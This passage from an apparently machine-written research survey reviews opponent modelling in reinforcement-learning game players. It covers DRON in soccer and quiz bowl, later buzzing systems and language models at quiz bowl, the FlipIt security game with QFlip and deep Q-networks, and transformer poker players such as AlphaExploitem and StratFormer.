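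Opponent modelling may not fully explain either effect. A map of zeros is unlike anything the player saw in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The plain DQN lacks the history of past observations as well as the opponent model, so the steadier training might come from the history instead. He and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. Most of the results are based on three training runs.

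How much the predictions helped also depended on the rival's goal. Against a rival that tried to keep food away from the player, the model added at most 0.12 items per game on the map with scattered food after three-step training. Petran and Edelkamp attribute this to the rival going wherever the player is going, which the player already knows.

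## Learning when to buzz in quiz bowl

In their second test, He and colleagues pitted DRON against real people, using a kind of record that researchers had started to collect four years earlier. *Besting the Quiz Master* (Boyd-Graber, Satinoff and colleagues, 2012) describes a website that showed old quiz bowl questions one word at a time. Visitors pressed the space bar to stop the text and then typed an answer. In two weeks, 461 people answered more than 43,000 questions. The researchers then took the site down, but according to *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019), players copied its code and built a successor, Protobowl, that was still popular years later. Most of the data in later studies comes from Protobowl.

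In the 2012 program, a content model guessed the answer after every word, and a classifier decided whether to buzz with that guess. The researchers trained the classifier to buzz whenever the current guess was right and to wait otherwise. They knew this was not always the best policy. If the rival is unlikely to answer, a player should wait until the guess is more certain, and a team that leads by 15 points on the last question should not buzz at all.

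The researchers tested the program by replaying the records, as Rodriguez and colleagues later did, but they left out cases where the person answered wrongly, which removed one of the best reasons to let a rival buzz first. With its best content model, the program lost an average of 0.86 points per question against the people in the records. It would have gained 4.67 with the same guesses and perfect timing, so poor timing accounted for a difference of about 5.5 points per question.

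Boyd-Graber and colleagues also gave the classifier a prediction of how many people would buzz within the next few words. This did not help once the classifier had the content model's probabilities. But they trained it only to recognise a correct guess, so information about rivals could have helped only by indicating how hard the question was. On a question about the composer Maurice Ravel, the program found the right answer but buzzed after more than half of the players had already given it. The researchers suggested that knowing who the opponent was might help in such cases, and left opponent models for future work.

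### Three facts about each rival

He and colleagues combined the 2012 data with records from Protobowl. They dropped answers with fewer than five questions and people who had played fewer than twenty. That left 37,700 questions, 1,045 possible answers and 3,610 players. Most of the buzzes came from strong tournament players. Some players buzzed early with varying accuracy, while others waited and were right more often.

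Their content model is a recurrent neural network that reads the question one word at a time and keeps a running summary. After each word, it assigns a probability to each of the 1,045 answers. A second network then decides whether to buzz or wait. Its input includes the content model's current and previous probabilities, the number of words read and whether anyone has already buzzed wrongly. The previous probabilities are included because a sudden jump in confidence is often a good moment to buzz.

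DRON also receives three facts about the rival: how many questions that person has answered, how far into a question they buzz on average, and how often they are wrong. Its mixture and joined versions use these facts as they do in soccer, and the mixture has three experts. The reward is the points the network wins minus those the rival wins.

The researchers compared DRON with two networks that lacked these facts. The plain DQN trained against the recorded players but could not distinguish between them. The other network ignored opponents. When its current guess was right, this second network received 10 points for buzzing and lost 10 for waiting. When the guess was wrong, it lost 15 for buzzing and received 15 for waiting. If the guess is right with probability p, buzzing is worth 25p − 15 on average and waiting is worth 15 − 25p, so this network should buzz whenever p is above 60%, whoever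 it is playing.

As in soccer, He and colleagues also trained versions of DRON to predict something about the rival. One predicted how close the rival was to buzzing, so if the rival buzzed at word 60, the correct prediction at word 30 was 0.5. Another predicted which of four types the rival belonged to, from earliest to latest buzzers.

| Average reward per question | No extra prediction | Also predicts the buzz | Also predicts the type |
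|---|---|---|---|
| DRON, mixture | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| DRON, joined | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Plain DQN | 0.95 | not tested | not tested |
| Network that ignores rivals | 0.80 | not tested | not tested |

Without extra predictions, the mixture network scored 0.34 more points per question than the plain DQN. Over a match of twenty tossups, that is about 7 points, less than the value of one correct answer.

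### Which rivals the gain came from

The next table groups the results by how much of the question the rival had usually heard before buzzing. Each cell gives the average reward, the percentage of questions on which the network rushed (buzzed early with a wrong answer), and the percentage on which it missed a chance to answer correctly before the rival.

| | 0–25% heard (4,800 questions) | 25–50% (18,000) | 50–75% (700) | 75–100% (1,300) |
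|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRON, mixture | −0.46 (6, 15) | 1.92 (10, 11) | −1.44 (18, 16) | 0.56 (22, 10) |
| DRON, joined | −0.86 (6, 15) | 1.65 (10, 11) | −1.35 (13, 18) | 0.81 (19, 12) |
| Plain DQN | −0.72 (4, 16) | 1.67 (9, 12) | −2.33 (23, 15) | −1.01 (30, 9) |
| Network that ignores rivals | −0.46 (9, 12) | 1.48 (14, 10) | −2.76 (30, 12) | −1.97 (38, 7) |

Nearly three quarters of the questions were against rivals in the second group, so the plain DQN learned timing that suited them. Against the rivals who buzzed latest, it buzzed too early 30% of the time, even though it could usually have waited for more clues. The mixture network buzzed too early 22% of the time and missed only slightly more chances.

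Against the earliest buzzers, where waiting gains little, the mixture network did exactly as well as the network that ignores rivals.

The gain per question over the plain DQN was largest against the opponents who buzzed latest, but they accounted for few of the questions. Each group of opponents contributed its gain per question multiplied by its number of questions to the total gain.

| Rival's usual buzz | Share of questions | Mixture network's gain per question | Share of total gain |
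|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% heard | 19% | 0.26 | 15% |
| 25–50% heard | 73% | 0.25 | 53% |
| 50–75% heard | 3% | 0.89 | 7% |
| 75–100% heard | 5% | 1.57 | 24% |

Over half of the total came from the most common group, where the gain per question was smallest. The average therefore depends heavily on who the rivals are. If all four groups had been equally common, the mixture network would have gained 0.74 per question instead of 0.34. That mix may be closer to ordinary play, since the average player in Rodriguez and colleagues' larger collection waited until 65% of the question had appeared.

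The joined network did slightly worse than the plain DQN against both groups of early buzzers, so its whole advantage came from the 8% of questions against late buzzers. On those questions, it also did better than the mixture network.

Some of these differences could be luck. A question usually moves the score by 10 or 15 points, so the standard deviation per question is probably about 10. Over 1,300 questions, the difference between two networks' average scores would then have a standard error of about 0.4 if their results were independent. The gain of 1.57 against the latest buzzers is about four times that, but the gain of 0.26 against the earliest buzzers is only 1.3 times its own standard error. The true standard errors are probably smaller than these estimates because all the networks played the same questions.

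### The ribosome question

He and colleagues illustrate DRON's timing with a question whose answer is "ribosome". It opens with an antibiotic that disrupts "this organelle" and ends by asking for the site of protein synthesis. Several people had buzzed at different points in the question. The mixture network changed its timing with the opponent, and in almost every case it buzzed just before the person did. The network without an opponent model buzzed at the same word every time.

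A player that buzzes just before its rival hears as many clues as it safely can. The mixture network's input included when the person buzzed on average, but not when they would buzz on this question, so some of the close timing must be luck. This is also a single example, chosen by the researchers.

When a person buzzed wrongly, the mixture network waited longer, since nobody was left to compete with it. The other networks still hurried. Waiting is good play here, but it doesn't require a model of the individual, because every network's input showed whether someone had already buzzed wrongly. The plain DQN had the information it needed to wait but didn't learn to use it.

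### What the reviewers objected to

An ICML reviewer was disappointed that the researchers had to choose the facts about each opponent by hand. The reviewer would have preferred a network that learned what to remember about an opponent and sometimes chose actions to find out what type of opponent it faced. The researchers planned to try learned features later.

The same reviewer asked whether the quiz bowl facts came from the training data or built up as the network played. In their reply to ICML, the researchers said they calculated them on the training set because the same opponent could appear many times. They had also divided the data by question, not by player, so DRON already had records of its test opponents. The experiment shows how useful such records are, but not how quickly a player could build one during a match or how DRON would do against opponents left out of the training data.

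The reviewer worried most that performance changed a great deal from one round of training to the next, especially in quiz bowl, so that a significant advantage in one round might reverse in the next. In reply, He and colleagues said that other studies had found similar swings in deep Q-networks. They also said that the advantage was not due to chance, because they had chosen each quiz bowl network by its results on a separate development set.

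That reply deals with only part of the problem. Choosing the round on separate data stops the researchers from picking whichever one happened to do best on the test, but it does not show whether retraining the networks would give the same ranking. The results with extra predictions give some reason to doubt that it would. Learning to predict the rival's buzz raised the joined network's reward by 0.30 and lowered the mixture network's by 0.29. Both changes are nearly as large as the mixture network's gain over the plain DQN, and they reverse the order of the two designs. The evidence that the rival's record helps is stronger than the evidence for either way of using it, since five of the six versions of DRON beat the plain DQN by at least 0.09 and the sixth by 0.05.

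Another reviewer wanted to see the networks play each other. The researchers replied that opponent modelling is unnecessary when both players' strategies are fixed. That is true of a single fixed opponent, which a network can treat as part of the game, but not of a mixture of fixed opponents, such as the recorded players.

A recorded player also cannot react to DRON. If DRON kept buzzing just ahead of a live opponent, the opponent could start buzzing earlier, and DRON would keep using an outdated average. Rodriguez and colleagues report that human opponents in their live exhibition matches usually adapted to how the system played.

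### A sequel that ignores the rival

Rodriguez and colleagues, including He and Boyd-Graber, had far more data on rivals than the 2016 study, but they built a buzzer that does not model the opponent. They acknowledge that a player who knew exactly what the opponent would do could score more by waiting whenever the opponent was about to make a mistake. They aimed instead for a buzzer they call "locally optimal", which answers as soon as its own guess is right.

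The main advantage of this goal is that it makes training much simpler. At every word in an old question, the researchers can check whether the current guess is right and label that word "buzz" or "wait". The buzzer then learns from these labels, as the 2012 program did, so the researchers don't have to simulate matches to find out how a decision turned out. Keeping the buzzer separate from the part that guesses also makes both easier to train and repair.

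Deciding when to buzz is still difficult, because a neural network's probabilities are often too high. The simplest buzzer buzzed when the probability of the top guess passed a fixed threshold. Better versions used the scores of the top ten guesses, the gaps between them and how they had changed since earlier words. Frequent changes in the top guess suggest that it is unreliable, whatever its current probability. The researchers trained these versions on questions that the guessing network had not seen, so that the buzzers would learn how reliable its guesses were on new material.

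They scored the buzzers by "expected wins", the chance of answering correctly before an average player does. A correct answer at a given point earns

1 − (records in which the player had answered correctly by then) / (all records)

If 40 of 100 recorded players had answered correctly by the middle of a question, a correct buzz there earns 0.6, and a wrong buzz earns nothing. Other players' habits affect a buzzer's score but not its decision to buzz, and the score represents all opponents as one average player.

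| Buzzer | Correct word-by-word decisions | Expected wins | Quiz bowl score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | not reported | 0.013 | −9.98 |
| Simple neural network | 84.0% | 0.272 | −2.31 |
| Recurrent network | 84.9% | 0.302 | −1.01 |
| Perfect knowledge of its own guesses | 100% | 0.502 | 2.19 |

The two neural networks made nearly the same proportion of correct decisions, but the recurrent one scored 1.3 points higher. A buzzer makes a decision at every word, and one wrong buzz near the start forfeits the question, even if all the later decisions would have been correct. The recurrent network was less likely to buzz wrongly early on.

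These results also suggest why modelling the rival was not the first priority. A player that often misjudges its own answers can gain a lot by judging them better before it needs to model its rival. Judging its own guesses perfectly would have added 3.2 points to the recurrent network's score, while modelling the rival gave DRON's mixture version a gain of 0.34 over the plain DQN. The comparison is rough because Rodriguez and colleagues used about 25,000 possible answers instead of 1,045, and the 3.2 points is an upper limit that no real buzzer would reach.

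A redesigned system with the recurrent buzzer beat strong human players 260–215 in a live match at the 2017 national high school championship. An earlier version had lost 145–345 there the year before. Since the guesser had changed too, the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from timing. Rodriguez and colleagues list opponent modelling as future work. They suggest modelling whole teams, whose members know different subjects, and rivals who change their play during a match, such as when they fall behind.

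### Language models at the buzzer

Large language models store far more knowledge than these earlier guessers, but they still have to decide when to commit to an answer. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 243 new questions. Writers saw a model's guess after each sentence and revised their clues until the model's guesses stayed wrong for most of the question. Then 17 human teams and three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct) played 93 matches, 55 of which were between people and a model.

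Each model buzzed when its confidence passed a threshold. Sung and colleagues used He and colleagues' records of human play to choose the thresholds that gave the best chance, measured by expected wins, of answering correctly before the average player. They calculated every model's buzzes before the match began, so a model's timing on a question did not depend on which team it faced or who had buzzed first on earlier questions.

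The models were again weakest at judging their own answers. When people had a correct guess, they were usually more than 50% likely to buzz with it, while the models stayed below 45%. The models also buzzed with wrong answers more often, especially early in the question. Players called GPT-4 "too aggressive". The thresholds may partly explain this, because they came from ordinary questions and the new questions were written to mislead models. All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what current models know.

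*GRACE* includes a measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The measure gives more weight to clues at which few human teams have answered correctly, so a confident mistake early in a question counts for more than one near the end, when most people know the answer. As with expected wins, the calculation treats the human players as a group.

A 2026 competition entry relies even more on the model's own confidence. Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, describe the system that came top in QANTA 2026, a quiz bowl challenge for AI systems that includes questions with pictures. For tossups, they prompted the small model GPT-4.1-mini to give an answer and its probability of being right. They define the value of a buzz as

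probability of being right − 0.5 × probability of being wrong

The formula gives a positive value whenever the model's confidence is above one third. In development tests, answers given with less than 90% confidence were often unstable, so the system buzzes only at 90% or above. The formula leaves out the points a rival may win after a wrong answer and the chance that the rival will buzz first.

The system buzzed on 94.2% of tossups and answered 72.5% of those correctly. If its stated confidence had been accurate, it would have answered at least 90% of them correctly. Science questions were a particular problem during development because the model's confidence rose too high after a single number or measurement. Das and Provath added an instruction that kept its confidence down until another clue supported the answer.

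Unlike DRON in 2016, none of these systems keeps a record of an individual opponent. *GRACE* models the opponent as an average drawn from past play, and Das and Provath's formula does not include an opponent.

In another recent experiment, people learned the buzzing habits of AI teammates rather than opponents. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) ran tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents chosen from a pool of 16. The agents could buzz on tossups without their teammates' approval, and 29.4% of their buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'. After any question, a team could mute an agent, preventing it from buzzing for the rest of the game. One agent interrupted a question after a few words about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the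 agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Gor and colleagues estimated how the nine teams would have scored without muting, and found that eight scored more by muting. Those eight captured 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of every question and buzz. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have. Some delay is hard to avoid, since a team learns that an agent buzzes recklessly mainly by losing points to its mistakes.

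## When to move in FlipIt, where the rival's moves are hidden

An intruder can steal a password without the owner noticing, so the owner has to decide when to change it without knowing whether anyone else has it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) turns this problem into a game of the same name.

An attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password, a cryptographic key or a server. Either player can move at any time, for a fixed cost, and whoever moved last controls the resource. The defender might move by resetting the password, and the attacker by stealing it again. Neither sees the other's moves. A player learns who held the resource only by moving, and the move is wasted if that player already had control. Each player wants to maximise

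share of time in control − cost of a move × moves per unit of time

In the version of FlipIt that lets a player model the rival, each of the player's moves also reveals when the rival last moved. An intruder might find this time in a server's logs. If the rival has moved several times since the player's previous move, the player learns only about the latest one, so the record of the rival's moves has gaps, much like the cut-off observations in quiz bowl.

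### What predictable timing is worth

Suppose the rival moves once every 10 time units on average and a move costs 1. A periodic rival waits exactly 10 units between moves, starting at a random time. A memoryless rival is equally likely to move at any moment, however long ago it last moved, so the times between its moves follow an exponential distribution.

A player who learns when the periodic rival last moved can predict all its future moves. By moving just after each one, the player controls the resource almost all the time. Subtracting 1 for the player's move every 10 units leaves a net gain of 1 − 1/10 = 0.90 per unit of time.

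Against the memoryless rival, the time of the last move is no help in predicting the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the best plan is to ignore it and move at a fixed interval δ. If the rival moves at rate λ and a move costs k, the player nets

(1 − e^(−λδ)) / (λδ) − k/δ

The first term is the share of time in control. The best interval δ satisfies e^(−λδ)(1 + λδ) = 1 − λk. With λ = 0.1 and k = 1, δ is about 5.3. The player then has control 78% of the time, and subtracting 0.19 for moves leaves a net 0.59. Moving every 10 units would net 0.53, and moving every 2 units would net 0.41.

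| Rival's timing | Best plan | Player's net | Rival's net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic, and the player sees its last move | move just after the rival | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Periodic, and the player knows only its average rate | move every 4.5 units | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Memoryless | move every 5.3 units | 0.59 | 0.12 |

The player gains 0.31 when the rival is predictable, the difference between 0.90 and 0.59. The rival loses 0.22, assuming its moves also cost 1. The other 0.09 is what the player saves by moving less often.

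A regular schedule does no harm if the other player never sees it. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, when neither player gets any feedback, a periodic schedule with a random start beats any schedule of independent random waits with the same average rate. Recent theory often keeps to this case. For example, *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game but still assumes that both players move periodically.

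A rival whose timing is visible can do better than pure randomness by waiting a fixed time after each move and then a random time. In van Dijk and colleagues' simulations, this raised its net result by 15% to 140%, depending on the costs. A rival can also defend itself by moving often. If it moves periodically, more than once per time unit, and each of the player's moves costs 1, the player can't profit from any schedule and should give up. The rival can sustain this only if its own moves cost much less, as they might for a company that can restore its servers automatically.

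### The Greedy rule

Van Dijk and colleagues also proposed a general rule, called Greedy, for rivals whose waits come from any known distribution. After each move, Greedy uses the time since the rival's last move to work out how likely the rival is to move at each later moment. It then chooses the wait z that maximises

(expected time in control during z − cost of a move) / z

If even the best wait has a negative value, Greedy stops playing for good.

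This rule finds the best fixed interval against a memoryless rival, but it has a one-in-ten chance of failing badly against the periodic rival in the example. Suppose a player using the rule makes its first move 9.5 units after the rival's last one. The player will have control for only half a unit, which is worth less than the cost of a move, so it quits and gives up 0.90 per unit of time from then on.

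Greedy can also reject a move whose benefit comes later. In van Dijk and colleagues' example, a move costs 5, and the rival waits 1,000 units 99% of the time and 1 unit otherwise. Just after a rival's move, Greedy retakes the resource and schedules its next move for 1,000 units later. It rejects an extra move after 1 unit because that move earns too little in that first unit to cover its cost. But the extra move also removes a 1% chance of losing control for 999 units, an expected gain of about 10.

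The more practical difficulty is that Greedy needs the rival's exact timing distribution. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a player could learn the distribution first and then respond to it. The losses incurred while learning become negligible over an infinite game, but they can matter in real contests, which are finite.

### QFlip's states and its substitute reward

Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, skipped estimating the distribution. Their program uses Q-learning to decide at each clock tick whether to move or wait. Like DRON, it models the rival implicitly.

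The program can describe the state by the time since the rival's last known move, the time since its own last move, or both. The first suits periodic rivals and the second suits memoryless ones. With both, the program doesn't need to know the type of rival in advance, but it has far more combinations to learn about.

The natural reward for a move is the extra time in control that it brings, minus its cost. The program cannot calculate this when it moves, because the reward depends on when the rival moves next, and it may not be able to calculate it afterwards either. Suppose the program moves at tick 10 and the rival moves at ticks 13 and 18. When the program moves again at tick 20, it learns only about the move at 18. It appears to have held the resource for 8 ticks, but it held it for only 3.

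Oakley and Oprea therefore use a substitute:

- 0 for waiting
- −k for moving while already in control
- (ρ − k)/c for taking control from the rival

Here ρ is the rival's average interval between moves, and c is a constant that the researchers set to 5. QFlip is meant to estimate ρ by moving several times at the start, and to quit if a move costs at least ρ. In the tests, however, the researchers calculated ρ from the rival's true settings. QFlip was therefore given the average of the rival's intervals but not the shape of their distribution.

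The substitute reward is not the same as the net result, but it can lead to nearly the same timing. Take a memoryless rival that averages 100 ticks between moves, with a move cost of 10. Taking control earns 18 and a wasted move loses 10, so moving breaks even when the rival has had a 36% chance of moving, which takes about 44 ticks. The best interval is 53. By the earlier formula, moving every 44 ticks gives up only about 1% of the available benefit. (This calculation ignores future rewards, which QFlip discounts but does not ignore.)

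### Why QFlip learns a periodic rival's schedule

Oakley and Oprea prove that QFlip eventually plays optimally against a periodic rival if QFlip ignores future rewards and a move costs less than the interval between the rival's moves. The proof uses the time since the rival's last known move as the state.

Suppose the interval is 50 ticks and a move costs 25. In states 1 to 50, the rival has not moved again. If the program has control in these states, moving earns −25 and waiting earns 0. As random exploration falls toward zero, the program stops moving in them. In state 51, the rival has just moved, so a move takes control and earns (50 − 25)/5 = 5.

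The program still has to discover this reward. Both actions start with a value of 0, and the program breaks ties at random. It keeps returning to state 51, so with probability 1 it eventually tries moving there. From then on, moving has the higher value, and once exploration has faded, the program moves one tick after each of the rival's moves.

In simulations, QFlip came close to the optimum against this rival in as few as 8,000 ticks, or 160 of the rival's moves. That many moves would take about 13 years if the rival moved once a month. With a lot of random exploration, QFlip took about 64,000 ticks. A player who already knew that the rival was periodic could find the interval from a handful of observed moves, but QFlip needs far more because it doesn't assume a type. Against the memoryless rival that averages 100 ticks between moves, it needed about 16,000 ticks when each move took little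 off its score. When each move took off a lot, the simulations ran for up to 4 million ticks.

### QFlip against Greedy

Against the periodic rival, QFlip's average benefit was 5% to 50% higher than Greedy's for move costs below 45. Greedy's tendency to quit explains this advantage. At a move cost of 25, Greedy should quit in half its games and earn about half the available benefit. QFlip's lead would then be nearer 100% than 50%, so the reported range looks low. A player who knew the rival's interval and moved after each of the rival's moves would do at least as well as QFlip.

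The result against a rival with uniformly distributed waits is more informative, because the best response to such a rival is not obvious. QFlip did 15% better than Greedy against this rival, even though Greedy had the exact distribution. The 15% is an average over 10 runs at a single move cost, and QFlip played for millions of ticks. Against a rival with normally distributed waits, QFlip averaged 0.76, but the researchers' software could not find Greedy's best move, so the two could not be compared.

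### A neural network in place of the table

Greige and Chin (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game*, replaced the table with a deep Q-network. The network's inputs are the time since the player's own last move and the time since the rival's last known move. Each time the player moves, the reward is the time it seems to have held the resource since its previous move, minus the cost of moving. Oakley and Oprea had rejected this kind of reward because it credits the current move with the result of an earlier one. It also leads to the error in the example above, where the player is credited with 8 ticks of control instead of 3. Greige and Chin give future rewards nearly full weight, so a well-timed move still gets credit when its reward arrives later.

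The network played the defender, who keeps the resource if both players move at once. It learned to wait for the length of a periodic rival's interval between moves, and never to move if the rival moved too often for any response to be profitable.

Greige and Chin report that the network also learned the optimal response to memoryless rivals, but they describe its waits between moves against them as widely spread. The best response is to move at a fixed interval, so the network had probably found a good schedule but not the best one. The difference in score may be small, since in the earlier example even an interval nearly twice the best one lowers the score by only 0.06.

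They also let the defender check who has control without taking it, which takes fewer points off the score than a move. Adding this action slowed learning and did not raise the final scores. They suggest checking would be more useful if players had a limited budget for moves.

### When the rival can change its timing

The main weakness of both studies is that every rival kept the same timing distribution throughout. A real opponent who lost control just after every move would have a strong reason to change its timing. If the periodic rival in the first example becomes memoryless while the player keeps moving every 10 units, the player's net result falls from 0.90 to 0.53, and the rival's rises from −0.10 to 0.27. The rival would get only 0.12 once the player had adjusted, so it benefits from any delay in that adjustment.

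QFlip would probably adjust slowly if its rival changed strategy. Like Poki, it gives old results as much weight as new ones, and it explores less each time it revisits a state. Both features help it settle on a response to a fixed rival, but they make that response harder to unlearn.

Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *PoolFlip*, that a defender may have to cope with a new attacker immediately, without thousands of moves to study it. They train a single defender against a pool of five scripted attackers. One moves periodically, one moves in bursts, and one becomes more likely to move the longer it has waited. The other two check the resource at intervals and retake it if they have lost it. After each round of training, they test the defender against every attacker and use the results to set how often it faces each one in the next round.

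| Defender | Average reward against the five attackers |
|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 |
| One defender, trained against the pool | 31.1 |
| One defender, trained against each attacker in turn | 23.2 |
| Best scripted defender | 13.8 |

Games lasted 100 ticks, and players earned 1 point for each tick in control and lost 2 points for each move. The defender trained against one attacker after another matched the specialist only against the last attacker, which suggests that it had partly lost what it had learned against the others.

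Against seven attackers that were not in the pool, the pool-trained defender averaged 32.3, compared with 14.2 for the one trained in turn. But these attackers were the same kinds of script as those in the pool, with different settings. Cadet and colleagues found that the defender did better against attackers whose intervals between moves were multiples of the 4 ticks used in training. It scored 45.9 against a rival that moved every 8 ticks and 29.6 against one that moved every 6. Slower rivals are easier to beat, but that explains only part of the difference. Perfect timing would earn about 75 points against the slower rival and 67 against the faster one, so the defender got 61% and 44% of the available points.

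The two attackers that check the resource react to the defender by fixed rules and never learn when it tends to move. Van Dijk and colleagues left open how to play when both sides adapt, which they called the most challenging version of the game. Cadet and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added earlier copies of the defender to the pool and set a very low penalty for checking. The defender got worse against the scripted attackers. When two copies played each other, both kept checking and retook the resource whenever they had lost it, and the game ended in stalemate.

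## Transformers and language models that read past hands

Cadet and colleagues trained one FlipIt defender against a pool of attackers so that it could play a new attacker without studying that attacker first. Some poker programs also train against many opponents, but they receive a record of the hands already played against the current opponent and learn during training how to use it. The network stays the same during a match as the record grows.

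In 2017 and 2018, Xun Li and Risto Miikkulainen built early players of this kind from recurrent networks. They improved them by evolution, repeatedly keeping the best players and varying them. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) points out that these networks read statistics calculated from earlier hands, not the hands themselves. The designers had to choose those statistics beforehand, as He and colleagues did for DRON.

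### How AlphaExploitem summarises a session

AlphaExploitem plays Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, and it trains in sessions of 100 hands. It reads past hands with two transformers, networks in which each item in a sequence draws information from the others and training determines how much weight each one gets. The first transformer reads the events of one completed hand at a time and condenses them into a vector. Each event has a label that marks it as AlphaExploitem's own action, the rival's action, a private card, a shared card or a card the rival revealed. The second transformer condenses the vectors from all completed hands into a single vector for the session.

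AlphaExploitem uses separate parts of its network to describe the past hands, the current cards and the current betting. It joins the three descriptions, and further layers turn them into a probability for each action. The design extends AlphaHoldem, an earlier program that treats every hand as if it were the first.

A record of whole hands includes information that betting frequencies leave out. Loki was designed on the assumption that a rival who raised 30% of the time did so with its best hands. AlphaExploitem reads the past hands themselves, so if a rival has raised several times and then turned over a jack, the program can use those bluffs as evidence for calling the next raise.

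AlphaExploitem learns from its winnings, without examples of correct play. In Leduc, its training rivals come from three groups:

- a league of five strong past versions of itself, in which a new version replaces the lowest-rated member if its own rating is higher
- eight scripted players with obvious faults, such as a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time and a "folder" that folds 95% of the time
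- 25 older versions of itself, which read their own records of the session and can therefore adapt

Training against the league teaches sound play, but strong players have few weaknesses to exploit. The scripted players provide many more, and the older versions may have weaknesses that the script writers didn't anticipate.

Against the scripted players from training, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blinds per hand in Leduc and 0.38 in Kuhn. A player in the style of AlphaHoldem, with no record and only a league to train against, won about 0.5 and 0.03. (Neither game has blinds, and the paper uses "big blind" for one chip, the size of the ante.)

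That comparison changes two things, because the AlphaHoldem-style player lacked both the record and the practice against weak rivals. Murgoci and colleagues therefore also trained a player without the record against the new mix of rivals. They report that AlphaExploitem also did better than this player in Leduc.

### What happens when the record disappears

The researchers then hid the record from the trained AlphaExploitem and changed nothing else. The table compares the results, averaged over eight training runs, with what an equilibrium player would win from the same rivals.

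| Winnings in big blinds per hand | Equilibrium player | AlphaExploitem, record hidden | AlphaExploitem, full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, rivals from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Leduc, held-out rivals | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
| Kuhn, rivals from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Kuhn, held-out rivals | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Without the record of past hands, AlphaExploitem won about half as much in Leduc and less than a third as much in Kuhn. This is good evidence that it adapts, because an empty record, unlike the blank map in Petran and Edelkamp's test, also occurs in training, at the start of every session.

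Murgoci and colleagues call the gap a lower bound on what the record contributes, partly because they found that the player without it still did better than equilibrium play in Leduc. Against the held-out rivals, however, that player did slightly worse than equilibrium play. The gap may well overstate the record's value, since a player trained without a record would probably play better than one that was trained with a record and then lost it. Against the Leduc rivals from training, AlphaExploitem with the record hidden won only about as much as the AlphaHoldem-style player, which had never trained against them.

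Hiding the record of past hands also doesn't show how AlphaExploitem uses it. A more informative test would be to give it the record of a player who folds often while it plays a maniac who never folds. If it uses the record as a description of its current opponent, it should start bluffing.

AlphaExploitem won slightly more from the twelve held-out Leduc rivals than from the eight it had trained against, but the held-out rivals made bigger mistakes. A best response would have won an average of 1.92 from them and 1.53 from the training rivals. AlphaExploitem's share of the possible winnings therefore fell from 72% to 60%. In Kuhn it fell from 94% to no more than half. Some held-out rivals also closely resemble the training ones, such as a softer maniac that raises 75% of the time.

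Against an equilibrium player in Leduc, AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even. This is little evidence of how exploitable it is, since a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock also breaks even against an equilibrium player. Unlike Li and Huang's program, AlphaExploitem has no certified limit on its losses.

### StratFormer learns to predict before it exploits

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) also train a transformer, StratFormer, to read past hands of Leduc, but they give it the right answers during training. At every decision by either player, StratFormer receives 25 numbers. Nine describe the part of the hand visible to it, and one shows whose turn it is. The other fifteen show how often the opponent has folded, called and raised so far, measured overall, in each betting round, when facing a raise, and when not facing one. StratFormer reads up to about 375 hands, but it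 still relies on statistics that people chose.

StratFormer first learns to copy an equilibrium strategy, until it matches 96% of that strategy's actions. It then learns to predict the rival's actions. During this second stage, the equilibrium strategy chooses StratFormer's actions, except for 15% that are chosen at random so that the training data includes rivals' responses to unusual plays. The stage ends when the prediction error falls below 0.65, which corresponds to giving the rival's actual choice a probability of about 52%. Giving all three actions the same probability would produce an error of 1.10. The error cannot reach zero because the rivals choose partly at random.

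In the last stage, StratFormer plays its own strategy and learns to move from equilibrium towards a best response. Training reduces

λ × (mismatch with equilibrium) + (1 − λ) × (mismatch with the best response)

where λ = 0.35 × (1 − exploitability / 0.40), or zero if that is negative. For a rival with an exploitability of 0.20, λ is 0.175, so the best response gets most of the weight. Above 0.40, the network simply learns to copy the best response. The training program knows how exploitable each rival is, but in a match the network has to judge this from the record. Like a restricted response, StratFormer is meant to stay closer to equilibrium when there is less to gain, but λ doesn't limit its losses.

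Caen and colleagues create StratFormer's opponents by distorting an equilibrium strategy. They shift its probabilities in one direction, such as towards calling, but only where the strategy mixes actions. These opponents should lose almost nothing to an equilibrium player, because the actions an equilibrium strategy mixes all do equally well against an equilibrium player. The equilibrium player's winnings against them ranged from −0.05 to +0.04 big blinds per hand. Nearly all of StratFormer's gains are therefore winnings that equilibrium play would have missed.

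The test used six kinds of rival, each in a mild and a strong version. None had appeared in training, but they were made by the same procedure as the training rivals. StratFormer and the equilibrium player each played 9,000 hands against every rival, and both were dealt the same cards. The table shows how much more StratFormer won than the equilibrium player, in big blinds per hand.

| Rival | Mild: exploitability | Mild: gain | Strong: exploitability | Strong: gain |
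|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Calls too much | 0.23 | −0.171 | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Loose and aggressive | 0.25 | −0.020 | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Tight and passive | 0.33 | +0.071 | 0.53 | +0.046 |
| Folds too much | 0.34 | −0.021 | 0.48 | +0.084 |
| Maniac | 0.46 | +0.173 | 1.26 | +0.821 |

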